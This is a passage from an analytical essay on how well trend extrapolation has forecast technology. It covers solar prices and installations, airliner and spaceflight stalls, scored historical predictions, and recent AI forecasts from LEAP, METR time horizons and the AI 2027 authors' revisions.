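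| Year | Central forecast, per watt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2020 | $0.41 | $0.13 to $1.30 |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05 to $1.27 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

At the end of 2025, solar panels cost about $0.09 per watt, according to PV Tech, or roughly $0.065 in 2013 dollars. The price had fallen by about 19% a year, twice as fast as the earlier trend. The 2025 price was within the predicted range but near the bottom of it, and under the model a price that low had only about a 5% chance. Part of the fall may not last, since manufacturers had built too many factories and many were selling at a loss.

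The forecast got the direction right, but its range for 2025 ran from a near-total fall in price to a rise of more than half. A range that wide reflects the forecast's uncertainty, but it isn't much help to someone deciding whether to build a power station.

Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11, which implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* gives 4.4 cents for large solar plants, which typically produce power for about two-thirds of the cost of home systems. Home systems therefore probably cost more than the central forecast, even though panels cost far less than forecast, so equally careful extrapolations of two solar trends can err in opposite directions. Land, wiring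 and labour haven't become cheaper as fast as panels have.

### Solar power and its official forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) did much worse than a simple trend line at predicting how much solar power the world would install. The table below combines figures from a blog post by the oil company Shell (2016) and from the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*.

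| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EIA in 1990: solar share of US electricity in 2010 | nearly 0.7% | 0.07% |
| EIA in 2000: the same share in 2020 | about 0.02% | 1.3% by 2016 |
| IEA in 2006: world solar electricity in 2015 | 34 terawatt-hours | 253 terawatt-hours |
| IEA in 2010: world solar capacity in 2030 | 294 gigawatts | more than that by 2016 |
| EIA in 2010: solar share of US electricity in 2035 | 0.03% | 1.3% by 2016 |

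The EIA's 1990 forecast was ten times too high, and its later ones were far too low. The IEA's 2006 forecast for total electricity in 2015 was within 2% of the actual amount, so its analysts weren't generally bad at forecasting. In pv magazine, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer report the same contrast across the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022. Total energy demand changes slowly, and forecasters mostly got it right.

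Koomey points out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the IEA started each new outlook from the latest, higher figure for yearly installations and assumed that installations would stay near that level. This is an extreme form of the trend damping that Harvey and Reimers saw in their experiments, and it continued for years after the pattern was obvious.

Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, attributes much of the error in solar forecasts to computer models that gave too little weight to Wright's law. Subsidies in places such as Germany and California created buyers, the extra production made panels cheaper, and cheaper panels attracted more buyers. The IEA had predicted growth of 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, but actual growth averaged 38%. Over a decade, growth of 19% a year, near the low end of that range, multiplies capacity by 5.7,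 while 38% multiplies it by 25. Even Greenpeace's forecasts were too low. The EIA also assumed that tax credits would expire on schedule, but politicians kept extending them.

The IEA defended its caution in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, using data up to 2017. The world installed 97 gigawatts of solar that year, after five years of growth averaging 27% a year. At that rate, yearly installations would pass 2,100 gigawatts in 2030, which the agency thought would take construction on a scale never seen before. It calculated that the existing policy goals of the leading countries and the European Union required only about 70 gigawatts a year.

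A reader who ignored this and extended the 27% growth would have predicted about 656 gigawatts for 2025. The world installed 664, according to PV Tech's *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025*. The prediction would have been this close partly by luck, because actual growth was uneven. The growth rates in the same report imply only about 243 gigawatts in 2022, when steady growth would have produced 320. Installations then rose by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025.

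A year later, the same extrapolation was far too high. It gives 834 gigawatts for 2026, but the research firm BloombergNEF expects 556, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). Early in 2025 the firm had expected 753, as pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) reports. China accounts for most of the recent cut. Its government stopped guaranteeing solar developers a fixed price and made them compete in auctions. Many countries also now have more solar power at midday than buyers want.

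Some analysts had expected a slowdown. BloombergNEF's Jenny Chase said in pv magazine's *BNEF flags potential global solar slowdown in 2026 as China cools* (2025) that China couldn't keep growing at its "breakneck" pace, but the firm's forecast at the time was still 649 gigawatts. Years earlier, Carbon Brief had noted that the IEA's repeated forecast of flat growth might one day prove right, because the spread of a new technology usually follows an S-curve. Even then, the forecast could be right about the shape of the curve but wrong about the level many times over. The world is still adding solar power in 2026, but less than in 2025.

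### Passenger aircraft and crewed spaceflight

Airliner speed is a well-known example of a trend that stopped. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 200 miles an hour, and the Boeing 707, which followed in 1958, at about 570. Speed had been doubling roughly every 15 years. Someone who extended that trend would have predicted about 1,340 miles an hour for 1976, the year Concorde began carrying passengers at about 1,350. If the trend had continued to 2026, airliners would now fly at around 14,500 miles an hour and cross the Atlantic in about 15 minutes. But Concorde retired in 2003, and a modern Boeing 787 cruises at about 560, slightly slower than the 707.

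Flying faster became expensive because drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. Political decisions then shrank the market. The US Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, and in 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Most passengers also preferred a cheap seat to a fast one. Only 14 Concordes flew for airlines, too few for manufacturers to gain the experience that makes a product cheaper under Wright's law.

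Progress in crewed spaceflight stopped more suddenly. In 1961 Yuri Gagarin reached a height of about 200 miles, and in 1968 the crew of Apollo 8 travelled more than 230,000 miles from Earth, over a thousand times as far. The following year an official US planning group proposed sending people to Mars in the 1980s. Members of the public extrapolated too. Between 1968 and 1971 more than 90,000 people joined the airline Pan Am's waiting list for flights to the Moon. But the last Moon landing was in December 1972, and over the next fifty years astronauts stayed within a few hundred miles of the ground.

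Politics, rather than physics, limited further progress in space travel. The United States had wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and once it had, few politicians wanted to keep paying. NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4% in the mid-1960s to about 1% a decade later. A forecaster in 1969 could have known everything about rockets and still been wrong, because the trend depended on a political goal that had just been met.

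Growth in processor clock speed also slowed sharply. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 100 megahertz in early 1994 and at 3,800 by the end of 2004, a 38-fold increase. Over the next twenty years the top speed less than doubled, because faster chips produced too much heat. Computers continued to improve because engineers kept adding transistors and used them to do more work at once. Someone who judged progress by clock speed alone would have thought in 2010 that computing had stalled.

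The trends in solar panels and transistors lasted partly because each improvement made the product cheaper and brought in more customers, which helped pay for the next improvement. Each faster airliner or longer space mission cost more than the last and needed someone willing to pay for it. This pattern comes from only a handful of cases, but it suggests asking who will pay for the next step before extrapolating a trend.

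### How often were old forecasts right?

Tests of cost trends don't cover most of what people want to know about the future, such as which inventions will arrive and how they will affect society. Several researchers have therefore scored old predictions about these questions.

The best-known set of forecasts is from 1967, when Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright had eight reviewers judge the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), and they found that fewer than half of the forecasts had come true by then. Andy Hines, a futurist and former colleague of Albright's, was surprised by the low score but got similar results when he graded the list himself.

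About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with under half in the other fields. Albright suggests that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers steadily becoming cheaper and more capable, and only had to expect the trend to continue. The economist Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that someone in 1966 who extended the recent pace of change in transport, materials, medicines and ways of living would have greatly overestimated future change, and would have underestimated it only in electronics. Kay wonders whether that one extraordinary industry has led people to exaggerate how fast the rest of the world is changing.

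Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much higher accuracy. They collected 81 predictions for about 2020, most of them from the 1990s, and had ten senior US Army scientists score their accuracy from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.76. Predictions were again more accurate for information technology. Those about gathering and using information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

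Much of the difference between reviews comes from what each one counted as a success.

| Review | Forecasts | What counted as right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Made by Americans, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way to it | under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Judged good and on time | under half |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts, 11 or more years ahead | Happened close to the predicted year | 14% |
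| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by about 2020 | A tested system existed anywhere in the world | 76% |

According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, so a 20-year forecast had to be right to within six years. In the military study, a prediction counted as fully correct if the technology had appeared at any time up to 2020, even if only as an experiment that no army used. Neither rule is unreasonable, but because they differ, 14% and 76% can't be compared as measures of the same skill.

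The same forecasts can look more or less accurate depending on how they are scored. Kott and Perconti report 76% for the average score, 81% for the share of predictions that were at least half right, and 89% for the share that pointed to a promising line of research, a standard that a forecast can meet even if the weapon it predicted still doesn't work.

#### Vague wording and easy predictions

Reviewers can't score a forecast that could mean almost anything, so Kott and Perconti left out statements such as "growing role of information". They also removed qualifications, turning a claim that a technology might exist if research went well into a claim that it would exist. This was unfair to careful forecasters. Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker, notes that the list of 100 innovations is perhaps the easiest part of Kahn and Wiener's book to evaluate, and a book's vaguer claims about society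 can easily go unscored.

Some predictions also required little foresight. One of the 81, published in 1996, was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, but the US Air Force already had one by then. Others contradicted each other. One forecaster expected high-power lasers on combat aircraft and another expected no laser weapons on aircraft, so at least one of them had to lose marks. A high score also doesn't account for the inventions that forecasters missed, which Kott and Perconti didn't try to count.

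Scores for individual forecasters are even harder to interpret. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who relies heavily on exponential trends continuing, graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and considered 86% of them correct. The programmer Dan Luu gives him an accuracy of 7%. They scored different lists of predictions, which might explain some of the gap, but surely not all of it. Generous and strict graders can disagree about whether a prediction came true even when they agree on the facts.

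Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that technical experts did at best slightly better than other people, and that specialists did no better in their own subject. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. People were significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself. A forecast that AI will pass some test is therefore probably more reliable than a forecast of how that will affect jobs.

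### Famous mistakes in both directions

Most people know old forecasts from collections of embarrassing quotations, not from reviews like these. In October 1903, the New York Times suggested that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. In 1956, Britain's Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called talk of space travel "utter bilge", less than two years before the first satellite was launched. People who expect rapid progress can use these stories to make doubters look foolish.

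People who doubt extrapolation can also cite examples. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that the next generation would have electricity too cheap to meter. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Kahn and Wiener expected undersea colonies, and Pan Am's customers expected flights to the Moon, but neither happened.

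These examples are not a random sample. Editors collect forecasts that were confident, wrong and funny, and leave out correct but dull ones, such as an engineer's prediction that next year's chips would be somewhat cheaper. A list of wrongly dismissed inventions also leaves out the many that critics dismissed and that did fail. To learn how often doubters or enthusiasts are wrong, a reader would need to count both their correct and incorrect forecasts.

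In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke named two kinds of forecasting mistake. A "failure of nerve" occurs when forecasters have the relevant facts but can't accept the conclusion they support. Woolley's remark is an example, since engineers already understood how a rocket could reach orbit. A "failure of imagination" occurs when the decisive facts are still unknown and forecasters don't allow for them. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what stars are made of, but within a few decades scientists were finding out by analysing starlight.

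Clarke drew these categories from examples and never measured how common they are. Both describe people who expected too little, and the scheme has no category for people who expected too much. Using it to judge a present-day sceptic therefore partly assumes that the sceptic is wrong. A failure of nerve is also easier to recognise afterwards. In 1976, when Concorde was flying, a person who doubted that airliners would keep getting faster would have seemed to lack nerve but would have been right.

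Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting group in California, said that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The internet seems to fit this popular saying, known as Amara's law, because the stock market crashed in 2000 and the internet later transformed the economy. But Amara didn't say how long the short run lasts, so believers can explain any disappointment by saying the technology needs more time. The law also suits technologies that eventually succeeded, and people rarely apply it to failures such as supersonic airliners. For solar power, the IEA's forecasts were already far too low within ten years.

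## How have forecasts of AI progress turned out?

Most of the famous predictions about when machines would match people at some kind of thinking overestimated the pace of progress, but the recent predictions that researchers have scored most carefully underestimated it.

### Famous predictions that came too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Chess took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Twenty years later, in 1985, the most successful commercial AI programs were sets of hand-written rules for narrow jobs, such as checking customers' computer orders. AI models now outperform most people at a good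 deal of mental work, but Simon's prediction, which also covers jobs such as plumbing and nursing, still hasn't come true.

Elon Musk said in 2015 that Tesla's cars would drive themselves completely in about two years, and in 2019 that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not begin a robotaxi service until June 2025, when it started a small one in Austin, Texas, with an employee in each car. Its rival Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other US cities. Self-driving cars arrived years later than Musk expected, and they operate only in some places.

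Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been talking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even if he meant only image reading, his advice was bad, because radiologists also choose scans, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

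### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Like the famous mistakes about other technologies, these examples can't show how often forecasters expect too much. A fair test requires fixing the questions beforehand and scoring all the answers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, set up such a test as a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were experts in the subjects covered or superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments.

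The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to have known answers. Both groups had given low odds to what AI went on to achieve:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
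| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters probably made something closer to one large mistake about the pace of AI than four separate mistakes, because the same advances in AI lay behind all four results. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. At the other extreme, if the Olympiad result guaranteed the other three, the chances would be 2.3% and 8.6%.

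The experts gave two to four times the superforecasters' odds. They may have understood AI better, or perhaps specialists expect a lot of whatever they work on, and this happened to make the experts' AI forecasts more accurate. Experts also expected more of green technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

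Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet the typical participant was no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. This supports extrapolating from trends less than it might seem to, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. The comparison also covers every subject in the tournament, not just AI. For the Olympiad, forecasters in 2022 had no trend to extend because AI systems had no record at the contest.

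### LEAP and the eight-hour task

In June 2025 the institute began a longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts who answer monthly surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include heavily cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. They spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. They disagree a great deal. About half of the variation in their forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

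Wave 8 of the survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included questions about METR's 80% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians in the first two rows below. The last row is calculated from those medians.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which AI reaches 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
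| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Doubling time this implies for the rest of 2026 | 216 days | 209 days | 255 days |

The best 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. METR's longest estimate of the doubling time, which uses every model since 2019, was 196 days, and its estimates from recent models were much shorter. These estimates are for the 50% horizon, but METR says the 80% trend is very similar. All three groups therefore expected growth to drop below even the long-run rate, much as Harvey and Reimers's participants flattened steep sales trends in their forecasts.

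Less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the other two median forecasts. In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and found that progress on checkable tasks was still exponential. The best 80% horizon of 2026 is very likely well above 3.5 hours.

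The dates for eight-hour tasks look late too. Starting from 3 hours 6 minutes in May, the horizon would reach eight hours in early November 2026 if it doubled every 131 days, and around the end of January 2027 if it doubled every 196 days. Even a forecast that left out Mythos Preview and used the slowest trend would have given August 2027.

The public's two median forecasts are especially inconsistent with each other. They imply that the horizon will double in the last eight months of 2026, then take another decade to grow from three hours to eight, which is less than one and a half doublings. The two medians may have come from different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone contradicted themselves. But it's what you would expect if people made the short-term forecast by adjusting the latest figure and the long-term one by picking a date that felt suitably far away.

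Superforecasters were more doubtful than the experts in 2022, but this time they named an earlier year. In the summer of 2025 and again in Wave 8, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average started lowest and rose least, from 7.18 to 7.25, over nine months in which AI improved quickly.

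### The Millennium Prize Problems

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million award from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Mathematicians had solved one when LEAP began. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, with a quarter of experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%. The median for 2030 was 20%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*.

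It took about a year. OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

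The event did happen, so an expert who gave it a 60% chance did fairly well, but the forecasts implied that it would probably take longer. A 60% chance over 15 years works out to about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant, and a 20% chance by the end of 2030 works out to about 4% a year. The median expert therefore gave roughly a 5% chance to what happened within the first year.

Forecasters remained cautious even after the Navier-Stokes problem was solved. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance of AI or anyone else solving another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A single event that forecasters had given a 10% chance would be weak evidence by itself. It counts for more alongside the tournament, because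 AI has repeatedly advanced faster in mathematics than forecasters expected.

Mathematicians had one late warning when OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime, and he found the proof of the full hypothesis far more shocking.

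Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) sets a stricter test, requiring an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median forecast among 17 people was December 2035. Alpöge's proof wouldn't pass that test as it stands, because he steered Claude towards a promising approach before Claude went beyond his command of some of the mathematics (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award him the prize, since its rules predate such tools.

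### LEAP's disputed scenario question

In LEAP's first report, the researchers also described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. They reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, but they later had to reword this result.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objects first to the survey's scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, write songs as good as a major label's, and control a household robot that loads the dishwasher. The survey had no option for AI barely improving. Respondents who see this called "slow" might well take it as a starting point and give higher answers than they would have unprompted.

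One of the report's researchers replied that panelists only had to pick the best match, so anyone expecting less progress could still choose "slow". The researcher added that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The institute hasn't run the question with a slower scenario as the lowest option, so nobody knows how much the wording mattered.

The other objection, which was harder to answer, was that the survey had asked for predicted vote shares rather than probabilities. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

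Two panelists can give the same average forecast while holding very different views of the future. One might be certain that opinion in 2030 will be divided and that 23% will choose "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that 90% of the panel will choose it, and otherwise expect only 3% to. The second panelist's average forecast is also 23%, but they would answer 3% if they reported the most likely share instead.

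The blogger titotal described the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and persuaded the Forecasting Research Institute. By 2 December 2025, the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the results. The correction doesn't affect LEAP's forecasts about time horizons or Millennium problems, which came from direct questions.

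Later events have slightly weakened the first objection. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems, even by the end of 2030, but by November 2026 AI had helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems in mathematics. The critic could still be right about the household robots, which Metaculus forecasters didn't expect until the middle of 2032.

### How the AI 2027 authors changed their dates

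The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AIs take over AI research during 2027 and soon become superintelligent. The group has revised its forecasts publicly ever since, so it is a good case for studying whether forecasters respond sensibly to news.

Progress soon looked slower than in the scenario. In August 2025, METR gave GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from 20 for the best earlier models. A commenter on tdo's post called this strong evidence against the group's model, whose curve reached four hours at the end of 2025. The commenter was right about 2025, since Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes in December, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Over the year, Kokotajlo and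 his colleagues Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic moved their forecast dates later.

The figure then rose to 1.5 hours by April 2026 and 3 hours 6 minutes in May, nearly seven times its December level. METR had revised its tasks in January, which may explain part of the rise. Still, a line through the earlier figures of 20, 25 and 27 minutes would have predicted about half an hour.

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again in 2026, at first by modest amounts. In August the group judged that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Kokotajlo gave an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. At roughly that point, a company would rather do its research with only its AIs than with the best human team in the world and no AI.

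By 10 November the group thought the world was five months ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

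#### Was the November revision an overreaction?

When a forecaster sees something that their model called very unlikely, either the model is wrong or the new evidence is. Suppose METR would report a speed-up of this size 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. (Those two numbers are made up.) Someone who fully trusted the 4% should then believe in the speed-up with probability

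$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.8}{0.04 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.1} = 0.25$$

and still think it more likely that METR had made a mistake. But someone who distrusted the model enough to start from 20% would end up at 67%. How far to move depends heavily on how much confidence the model deserved in the first place, and Lifland and colleagues evidently decided that it deserved less than METR did.

They may have gone too far in places. One of their methods keeps only the runs of the old model that match the factor of 1.7, and gives a median date of February 2027. This treats an uncertain estimate as a fact, since METR's range starts at 1.3 and outsiders can't examine most of the evidence behind the 80%. The group's simpler methods extend recent trends and give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between methods is less reassuring because several of them rely on Anthropic's figures for the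 same few months, so a mistake in those figures would shift their dates together. The group also published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

However, Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. The team considered other causes, such as a hiring spree or a research breakthrough, and concluded that these might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

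Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the real mistake came earlier. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs.) Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, and people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. On this view, forecasters who revised sharply in November were catching up after reacting too little, much like the people in Ostinelli and Luna's experiments who underestimated how much an event can speed up a trend. This seems right about the forecasters who had ignored Anthropic's figure, but it's less persuasive as a general rule, since insiders at AI companies have also been wrong about timing.

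Changing direction isn't a fault in itself. A forecaster who uses evidence well can't know which way the next revision will go, because anyone who expected to be more confident next month should be more confident now. What would be suspicious is too much movement. If $p_t$ is a well-calibrated forecaster's probability for some event at time $t$, then on average

$$\sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2 = p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)$$

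where $T$ is the time of the last forecast. Someone who starts at 50% and ends in certainty should rack up 0.25 in squared changes on average. A swing from 50% down to 20% and back uses up 0.18 of that and leaves the forecaster exactly as unsure as before. One swing like this may just be bad luck with the evidence. Several in a row would be a strong sign of overreacting to the latest news.

AI 2027 has reversed direction once so far, moving its forecasts to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026. Other well-known forecasters moved similarly. They could all have been responding correctly to the same evidence, or they could have been influencing one another. The changes did at least match the data, since the time horizon stalled in 2025 and jumped in 2026. But the stall poorly predicted the following year, so forecasters should be a little slower to assume that the latest pace will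 continue.

Surveys of AI researchers raise the opposite worry, that forecasts reflect habit more than evidence. The median date for human-level AI was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers had learned something or had returned to an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. In LEAP's Wave 8, experts who assumed that AGI would arrive this century gave a median date of 2050, again 24 years away. LEAP's definition was demanding, since the AI had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. Even so, it is hard to explain by evidence alone why the date stays about 24 years away while AI proves the Riemann hypothesis.

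### Capability and deployment

Simon overestimated what machines would be able to do. Since 2022, forecasters' biggest documented errors about capability have been underestimates, at least for work that a computer can check. Much less is known about other work. In METR's November tests, AI models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Naam finds that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle reliably inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would suggest. A forecast could therefore be too low for mathematics and too high for running a research project.

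Deployment adds delays that have little to do with AI's abilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects near-complete adoption eventually, but only after companies have worked through regulations city by city. Musk's and Hinton's predictions would have been too early even if the technology had arrived on time, because a working system still needs permits, insurance and someone to be held responsible when it fails.

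LEAP's deployment forecasts can't yet be scored. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030 and self-driving cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. The first forecast may be flawed because panelists were shown an estimate that AI assisted with 2% of work hours in late 2024, which the economists who produced it later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Measured from that midpoint, the forecast is a little over a fourfold increase, rather than the ninefold increase experts thought they were predicting. Experts who adjusted from the figure they saw would probably have forecast more than 18% if they had been shown 4.1%.

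AI 2027 was also less accurate about society than about software. When its authors graded the scenario in August, their largest error was about the public. They had expected AI to become a far more prominent issue, but the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey.

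## What do commentators disagree about when they argue from trends?

Commentators argue from the same charts as forecasters, but more loosely. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, made one of the best-known cases for trusting the charts in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He complained that people see an AI make mistakes at a task and conclude that it will never do the task well, although a few years earlier AI couldn't do it at all. Others, he wrote, notice little difference between two successive models and decide that progress has stopped. He compared them to the politicians and journalists who treated a Covid-19 pandemic as a remote possibility in early 2020, when the growth in cases already pointed to one.

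As a set of premises, the argument looks roughly like this:

1. AI's measured abilities have grown exponentially for years.
2. Whatever drives that growth will last for several more years.
3. The measurements reflect abilities that matter outside the tests.
4. People and organisations will put those abilities to use soon after they arrive.

Informed critics mostly accept the record of past growth and dispute one or more of the other premises.

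Schrittwieser made predictions that readers can check. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski recommends writing predictions down, because people who fail to imagine exponential growth may later avoid remembering their failure. Schrittwieser expected AI to be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, ahead of schedule, but only at a 50% success rate. At 80%, the best model had reached just over three hours by May. Whether he was right depends on how often an AI must succeed to count as able to do a day's work.

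### Present failings and permanent limits

Many people do make the mistake Schrittwieser described. Zvi, in *The Three AI Pills*, complains about people who remember ChatGPT's failings from years ago, or who dismiss AI because it recommended the wrong number of pizzas. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects more considered examples. The technology writer Cory Doctorow called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and the journalist Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything.

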